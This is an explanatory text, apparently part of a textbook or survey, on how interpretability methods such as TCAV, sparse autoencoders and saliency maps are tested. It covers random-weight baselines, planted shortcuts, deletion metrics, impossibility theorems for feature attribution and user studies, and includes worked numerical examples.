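TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) estimates whether a concept such as "stripes" matters to a category such as "zebra":

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and record the network's activations a at one layer for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, represents the concept.
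3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra logit f rises as the activations move in that direction: S = ∇f(a)·v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, the score is f = h₁ − 2·h₂, so the gradient at the hidden layer is (1, −2). If a concept has the direction (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so adding more of the concept lowers the score.

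The gradient at this layer is the same for every input, so the TCAV score is either 0% or 100% for almost any direction. This happens in every network at the layer that feeds the logits. A score of 100% is therefore weak evidence until we know what a meaningless concept would get. The tester replaces the striped photographs with another random set, repeats this many times, and compares the scores. At this layer, about half the random concepts get 100% and the others get 0%. If "stripes" gets 100% in all of 20 runs with different comparison photographs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

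Comparing a concept with random concepts can't show whether the network had to learn it, because both are tested on the same trained network. A random layer scrambles its input without erasing it, and a linear classifier can often recover a property from the result, so finding a direction for "stripes" is little evidence that training taught the network about stripes. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on the activations of the language model Pythia-1B, for properties such as a text's language or the profession of the person it describes. The classifiers were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for a model with random weights.

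### Concepts depend on the photographs that define them

A concept's direction also depends on the probe dataset, the labelled photographs that the tester uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. The first two rows of the table show the most important concepts for a scene, and the other rows show the labels that NetDissect gave to single units.

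| Explained | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Unit 435 | Runway | Airplane |
| Unit 239 | Pool table | Horse |

Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels. The TCAV directions also differed between the two datasets, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 for 32 concepts, although the directions detected their concepts well within each dataset.

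Two directions can be far apart and still detect the same thing. Suppose both hidden units of the two-unit network respond to dogs. One dataset might give "dog" the direction (1, 0), and the other might give it (0, 1). S is 1 for the first direction and −2 for the second, so dogs count in favour of the category in one explanation and against it in the other. Comparing each direction with random concepts wouldn't reveal this conflict, because each could easily outperform its own controls.

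Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that explanations change with the probe dataset because the datasets' contents differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. A tester can also recompute the explanation with a second probe dataset and distrust whatever changes.

They also propose checking whether the concepts are easier to learn than the categories they explain. They trained linear classifiers on the features of a standard image network and found that concepts were generally much harder to learn than scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network that can barely detect bathtubs is unlikely to recognize bathrooms by them. But it might combine several weak cues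 into a reliable answer, so a hard-to-learn concept makes the explanation suspect but doesn't refute it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Named concepts limit an explanation to properties that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network trained on the activations h of a larger one, usually a language model. Its encoder turns the activations for one token into a much longer list z in which nearly all numbers are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Wz + b. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in z shows how strongly that feature is present. Training minimizes

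‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σzᵢ

where the second term pushes the numbers in z towards zero. (Some versions simply keep the k largest.) For the language model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder might turn 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which about 160 are active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as legal terms.

Nobody can label so many features by hand, so researchers use automated interpretability. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

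### Autoencoders trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the weight randomization test on this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, and scored 100 features from each. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding that interpretability scores separated trained from random single-layer models.

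Random models can score well because they still represent each word consistently. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes, so its activity was easy to predict from the word alone. When the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the scores fell to about chance.

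This structure can survive random weights. If the activations are a combination Dz of a few features, multiplying them by a random matrix M gives (MD)z. This changes the features' directions but not z, the list of which features are present, so an autoencoder can find z again. Real networks also have non-linear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or add to it.

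Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. Features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models mostly still responded to one or a few. Only trained models had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions. The researchers therefore conclude that the average score doesn't show what training adds, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

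### Measures that do separate trained and random models

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more measures. Automated interpretability again separated the two versions only slightly, but most measures based on labelled data separated them clearly:

- **Sparse probing** predicts a labelled property from one or a few features. The trained model did much better. Features from the random model did about as well as its raw activations, or worse.
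- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse, for example, profession with gender. It switches off the features for gender and measures how much the classifier improves at profession. The trained model did much better here too.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** switches off the features for one category and checks that only that category's classifier gets worse. The random model did better.

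These results are strong evidence that trained and random models differ, but weaker evidence about the autoencoders. Probing raw activations gave 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so any reasonable explainer would show some of the same advantage in probing. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that they designed the measures to compare autoencoders on a single model.

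*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later found problems with two of the three measures. Scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation could fall as an autoencoder trained for longer. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well, and a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable measure in the audit. The probing result therefore deserves the most weight, and the random model's win on targeted probe perturbation deserves little.

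Two other studies from 2026 found differences without labelled data for probing:

- *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features directly in the activations, without an autoencoder. An unsupervised search of three random models turned up one candidate in 600 attempts, and its tokens ("widely", "itched", "installed") had nothing in common.
- *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measured how unevenly an autoencoder's features contribute to spanning the space of activations. In all ten layers it compared, the contributions were more uneven for the trained model than for the random one. It tested only one pair of models.

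### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Those experiments randomize the model and train the explainer normally, so a high score shows that scoring well doesn't require a trained model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the language model trained and fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values. A high score there shows that scoring well doesn't require well-chosen features. It isn't evidence against the model, because the activations still contain whatever the model learned, and even random directions pick up some of it.

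They compared normal autoencoders with three baselines. In the first, the decoder's directions are random and never change. In the second, the directions can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In the third, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so training sets only the thresholds and the decoder, not the patterns that features respond to.

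The best baseline reached 0.87 in automated interpretability, against 0.90 for trained autoencoders. It reached 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 in causal editing. Causal editing changes features so that the model answers, for example, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that it still answers that Parisians speak French.

No single baseline achieved all of these results. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, where 1 is a perfect copy.

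| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder nearly random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. "Nearly matched" is therefore fair for the best scores but overstates how well the baselines did as a group.

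The baselines are also less random than they sound, because two of the three have a fully trained encoder. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. In the baseline with a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. That baseline's probing score of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the same layer's raw activations, without an autoencoder.

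The nearly random decoder may learn a good deal about the true features without matching them. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any of its directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that its success can't come from finding true features. But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a true feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. The causal editing results fit this reading. The score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 when the researchers raised the required similarity to 0.95, and to about 0.56 with a fully random decoder.

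Causal editing scores also need a reference level. They average success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, a baseline that rebuilt none of the activations and performed at chance in the probing test scored 0.485, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.527. Both scores are close to 0.5, so we can learn little about either version from their similarity.

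The experiment still supports its main conclusion, that a good score on these measures doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluation, not a rejection of autoencoders. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure.

### Features that reappear

Another test is to retrain the autoencoder with different random starting weights and check which features reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of them. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable.

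On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, but automated interpretability scores could still be high. Stability therefore detects a random model when the interpretability score may not. It should also detect the random decoders of Korznikov and colleagues. Even if two nearly random decoders with different starting points both moved as far as they could towards the same true feature, the similarity between their directions would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

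Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different autoencoders lie in much the same region of the activation space, which each autoencoder divides differently. An unstable feature therefore isn't necessarily noise. But removing stable features from the rebuilt activations harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

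## Further tests: planted answers, removed inputs and human users

A method can pass the randomization tests and still be wrong. For example, if a bug in the display code moved every saliency map 50 pixels to the left, the maps would still change when the weights were randomized, but they would mark the wrong parts of every photograph. To detect such an error, a tester needs independent knowledge of what the map should show.

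### Shifting the input

The weight randomization test changes the model, so the map should change too. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed how the images were stored and adjusted the network so that its answers stayed the same. They expected the maps to stay the same as well.

Gradient times input can change even when the picture and the model's answer stay the same. Suppose a model takes a single pixel x and outputs 2x, and a new file format adds 1 to every pixel value. The model 2x − 2 then gives the same answers in the new format. A black pixel is stored as 0 in the old format and as 1 in the new one. Both models output 0 for it and have a gradient of 2, but gradient times input goes from 0 to 2.

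In a deep network, only the constants in the first layer need adjusting. If the new format adds m to the input, a unit with weights w and constant b gets the new constant b − w·m:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later layers therefore receive the same numbers as before. Kindermans and colleagues did this with a handwritten-digit classifier that was 98.3% accurate. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0.

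| Method | Same map in both formats? |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes |
| Gradient times input | No |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | No |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Yes |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on the baseline. A baseline of zeros is a black image in one format and a white image in the other, so each map compares the digit with a different picture.

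The shift can also differ from pixel to pixel, which lets someone choose what the map will show. To make gradient times input produce a picture s, they solve for the shift:

m = s / ∇f(x) − x

For a pixel with a value of 0.2, a gradient of 0.5 and a desired attribution of 0.4, the shift is 0.6. The researchers used a hand-drawn cat as the desired attribution s and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with either baseline then showed a cat in the explanation of a digit.

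For Integrated Gradients, this result comes more from the choice of baseline than from a fault in the formula. The method uses only the difference between the image and the baseline and the gradients along the path between them, so adding the cat pattern to the baseline as well would have left the map unchanged. A team that changes its preprocessing needs to convert its baseline in the same way.

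This test is easy to pass. Guided backpropagation passes even though its map doesn't depend on the network's last layer, and a program that gave every pixel the same attribution would also pass.

### Planted shortcuts

A tester who trains a network to rely on a shortcut knows what a faithful map should mark. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used the background as the shortcut, placing every bird in the training photographs in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

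They compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. The structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of them. It was below 0.1 for the other two, one of which squares SmoothGrad's result while the other takes the variance of the noisy gradients. Those two scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98, in a second comparison that used each method's own map of the empty background as the reference. That comparison is partly circular, since each method is judged against its own output. Still, most of the maps put much of the attribution on the background, so someone looking for this kind of shortcut can see it.

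Wrong labels were harder to detect. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training photographs, then compared maps of the same photograph from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with its incorrect label. The two maps were similar for all methods (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99), so they would hardly help anyone find the labelling errors.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens if the developer doesn't suspect the shortcut. They added a hospital's tag only to the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time. The table gives the SSIM for three comparisons.

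| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, tagged X-ray: its map and one that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged X-ray: its map and one that marks only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of the two networks for an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

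The methods mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they also mark it considerably when the network ignores it. On photographs of dogs, the gradient's map was closer to the tag-only map for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. To find out whether it does, a tester can add the tag to other images and check whether the network's answer changes, which is how the researchers confirmed the shortcut.

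A developer who has never thought about tags may look only at X-rays without them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal the problem in that case. For three of the methods, the two networks' maps of such X-rays differed a good deal, but a developer usually has no normal network to compare with. Two normal networks with different random starting weights might also produce different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected shortcuts.

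The methods did worst on a third kind of shortcut, a blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. A heatmap could at best mark the background, but could not show that the model relied on the blur.

### Networks that combine several cues

In these experiments, the network relied on a single thing, but Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) planted more complicated rules in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and show white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow seven different rules by choosing the labels, and checked each network on every combination of objects.

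Two of the rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five combine objects. One of them works like this:

- If both boxes are present, the answer is 1.
- If only the large box is present, the answer is 0.
- If the large box is absent, the letter decides: 0 for A and 1 for B.

The researchers counted a method as successful on a combination of objects if more than half of the total attribution was on the objects that determined the answer. For the simple rules, most methods did reasonably well on average, and DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule succeeded on every combination. For the complex rules, only one version of LRP did so, and only on one rule. Under the rule above, all methods clearly failed on images with only the large box or with both boxes. Maps from Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so nobody could have worked out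 the rule from them.

The gradient and Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests in 2018, but both sometimes failed here. The gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network all averaged below one half, even for the simple rules. None of these four methods multiplies the attribution by the input, a step that removes attribution from a background of zeros and so raises the share on the objects. This probably explains part of the difference between the methods. When the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results were far below one half, even for the simple rules.

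The correct answers in this test are also simplified. In an image with only the letter A, the network outputs 0 partly because the large box is absent, but a saliency map can't mark an absent object. The format therefore causes some of the failures, and a better method of computing attributions wouldn't fix them.

### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned the idea into a procedure for text:

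1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Take some of the training texts, insert the shortcut words at random places, and set the labels accordingly. Add these texts to the original data (here, they made it 20% larger).
3. Train one network on the mixed data and another on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first network should be right almost every time and the second about half the time.
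5. Compute the attributions and count how many of the shortcut words are at the top of the ranking.

They used words that didn't occur in the data, so nothing else could explain the result. Besides the single word, they tried a word that counts only if a second word is present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. The table gives the share of shortcut words found in SST-2 film reviews with two networks, BERT and an LSTM.

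| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, word and context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, word and context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, signed average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, neutral token as baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
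| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

No method is best for both networks. Gradient times input finds the single word every time in the LSTM but less than a third of the time in BERT, while the L2 norm of the gradient does better in BERT than in the LSTM. A score of about 0.5 for two words typically means the method finds one of them and misses the other. Someone who tested only the single word would therefore overestimate several of the methods.

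The results also depended heavily on how a word's attributions were combined. In BERT, the gradient found 99% of the single words with the L2 norm but 41% with a signed average. Dropping the signs before adding worked as well as the L2 norm. This supports the suspicion that the averaged gradient did well in the study by Atanasova and colleagues because the software had already dropped the signs.

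The planted words completely determined the label, whereas a real shortcut often only makes a label more likely. The test also covers only shortcuts that consist of particular words. It is still the most useful of these tests for developers, because they can repeat it with their own network and the kind of shortcut they are worried about.

### Removing what the map marks

Planting a shortcut requires training a new network. To test a map of an existing network, researchers usually remove parts of the input and measure the effect. A deletion test removes the most important pixels first, and if the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so the confidence should rise quickly. A third version removes the least important pixels first, and the confidence should stay high for as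 long as possible.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, summarize a deletion curve by the average fall in confidence over L steps:

score = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x) − f(xₖ))

Here xₖ is the image after k removals. The result depends on what replaces a removed pixel. In the two-unit network from the earlier sections, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the input is (2, 1). The replacement could be 0 or the average of the two inputs, 1.5:

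| Removed | Output, replaced by 0 | Output, replaced by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | −2 | 2.5 |
| Both | 0 | 3 |

When removed inputs are replaced with zeros, a map that ranks x₂ first scores (3 + 1)/3 = 1.33, and a map that ranks x₁ first scores (0 + 1)/3 = 0.33. When they are replaced with 1.5, the scores are −1.17 and −0.83, so the ranking of the two maps reverses even though the network and the maps are the same.

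Tomsett and colleagues found the same problem in a network that classified small photographs with 86% accuracy. Gradient times input was the best of four methods when they replaced the most important pixels with the average colour, but SHAP was the best when they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, the order of the methods was roughly reversed, and an edge detector was among the top two. An edge detector ranks flat areas of colour last, and filling a flat area with the average colour destroys little information, so the detector did well without using the network.

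The rankings also varied from image to image. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and about 0 if the rankings are random. People often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. An average over 10,000 images can therefore look precise without showing which method is best for the next image. The researchers tested only one network and presented their results as an illustration, but later work has found similar faults. For example, Huang and Chan's 2026 study of language models found that common removal scores favor methods that keep more words.

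One problem, as with masked words, is that the network may be reacting to the strange grey holes themselves, whatever they cover. The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") addresses this by removing the pixels ranked most important from every training image and training a new network on the result. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels contained information it needed.

But ROAR tests a different network from the one that the map explains. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the snow, and a faithful map marks the snow. If the tester removes the snow from all the photographs and trains a new network on them, that network can learn to recognize the dogs' faces and be just as accurate. The faithful map would then get a bad score. ROAR also gives one score for the method as a whole, so it can't show whether a particular map is right, and it requires training many networks.

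Even a perfect removal test shows only whether the network uses a pixel, not whether the pixel carries information about the category. Suppose a skin classifier subtracts the brightness of the healthy skin from that of a mole to correct for the lighting. The healthy skin is the same for harmless and dangerous moles, but changing it changes the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists many methods that give them an attribution, including the gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These attributions are faithful to the model, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude from them that healthy skin is a sign of disease.

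### A limit for Integrated Gradients and SHAP

People often use an attribution to predict what a small change to the input would do. They take a positive number to mean that increasing the feature raises the score, and zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion is safe for a large group of methods. The theorem has four premises:

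- **The method is complete.** The attributions add up to the difference between the score for the input and the average score for the baseline.
- **The method is linear.** If a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.
- **The baseline reaches beyond the change in question.** If someone asks about making a pixel 5% brighter, at least some of the baseline must lie outside that range.
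- **The model is flexible.** It belongs to a family that can combine any behaviour near the input with a wide choice of straight-line pieces further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. Under these premises, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model in the family has both. An example needs only one feature. Take an input of 2, a baseline of 0 and these two small ReLU networks:

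| | A: 1 + ReLU(x − 1) | B: 1 + 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score at 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Score at the input, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attribution of any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −1 |

A small increase in the feature raises the score of A and lowers the score of B, but the attribution is 1 for both. With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole difference between the score and the baseline score. By linearity, the same problem can occur in models with many features, since a feature whose contribution is simply added to the rest of the score keeps the attribution it would have alone.

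Someone who knows only the attribution therefore can't reliably tell whether the score rises or falls. If a rule decides between two behaviours from the attribution alone, its rates of correct decisions for the two behaviours add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is the total from tossing a coin.

The worst case could still be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did much better than guessing.

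Attributions can be correct even where the theorem applies. In the example, the score is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so an attribution of 1 is correct. The theorem rules out using that number, without further knowledge of the model, to answer a question about changes near the input. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which the attribution and the effect of a change agree, or to the gradient, which gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes.

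For larger changes, the user can simply try them. Suppose we want to know whether changing a pixel by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and we know that the output never changes faster than L times the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random trials detect such a sensitivity with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers estimate about 20,000 trials for a probability above 90%. This is practical for one suspected watermark but not for every group of pixels in a photograph, so the user needs a specific suspicion first.

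Two other impossibility results concern features that occur together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributing to each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions if they contain a group of correlated features, and proposes giving one attribution to the whole group. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if snow and a pale sky always appear together, one accurate network may rely on the snow and another on the sky. A faithful ranking would have to differ between the two networks, so it wouldn't be stable.

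### Whether people notice a faulty model

A faithful map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs, the network's answers and saliency maps, and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Median ratings were 3 or 4 for normal networks and 2 or 3 for networks that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-reliant networks didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended those networks. A network trained on wrong labels got medians of 1 or 2, mainly because participants could see that its answers were wrong.

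The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one group that the network might rely on a shortcut and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale.

| What participants saw | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Network with shortcut, not told | Network with shortcut, told |
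|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people a little more doubtful about the faulty network, but people didn't reject it, even after a warning. The median rating was below 3 only among participants who had received the warning and saw concept scores. Concept scores have an advantage here because viewers see the shortcut labeled as "tag", whereas with a map they have to interpret a bright corner.

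### Whether people learn to predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, when a map might have given the answer away. One control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network.

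The networks were trained to tell huskies from wolves, one family of leaves from another, and kit foxes from red foxes. In the husky task, the network had learned to rely on the background. Half of the answers that participants saw in the husky and fox tasks were wrong, so recognizing the animals did not help. The table shows accuracy relative to that of people who had studied without maps, so 1.34 means 34% more correct predictions.

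| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control, without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Bold marks results that were significantly better than those without maps. SmoothGrad helped in two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM was best for the huskies, where the evidence was a large area of background. For the leaves, where details such as veins mattered, the plain gradient did at least as well as any other method.

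The researchers then looked for a measurement that could have predicted these results. Deletion test scores were only weakly related to how much a method helped people, and if anything, methods with better scores helped less. Simpler maps, measured by compressed file size, helped somewhat more, but complexity didn't explain the failure with the foxes. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions looked for the two categories. If a map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know which property of the ears the classifier used to tell them apart.

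This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the strong correlation suggests. The 18 combinations of method and task come from only three tasks, and the husky and fox tasks also used different networks. A better test would compare similar-looking and different-looking categories on the same network.

### Ideal maps

Maps might fail to help people because the maps are inaccurate. To rule this out, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) used artificial "oracle" maps that followed simple rules, so that photographs with the same correct answer mostly had the same pattern of highlights. The participants all had experience with machine learning. Some chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph of a bus or train correctly. Others predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change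 a network's answer.

| Maps shown during study and test | Correct choice of network | Correct prediction about blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, including the largest, a fall of 19 percentage points with SmoothGrad. The published margins of error correspond to a very small sample of about six people per group. These margins also assume that all answers are independent, although each person gave a dozen or more. The study therefore can't rule out that the oracle maps help by about ten points, but it does show that people with training don't automatically read a simple, accurate map correctly.

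Their written comments suggest why. One of the two networks mistook cars for buses and trains, and 42% of participants with oracle maps mentioned this, against 17% without maps. But participants with oracle maps chose the right network only slightly more often, so noticing the pattern didn't improve their decisions much. In half of the cases in the blurring task, the network had found no bus or train, and blurring never changed its answer. Five in six participants without maps noticed this, compared with one in three with oracle maps and one in eight with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Some participants with Grad-CAM maps suggested viewing angles or streaks of colour as explanations instead.
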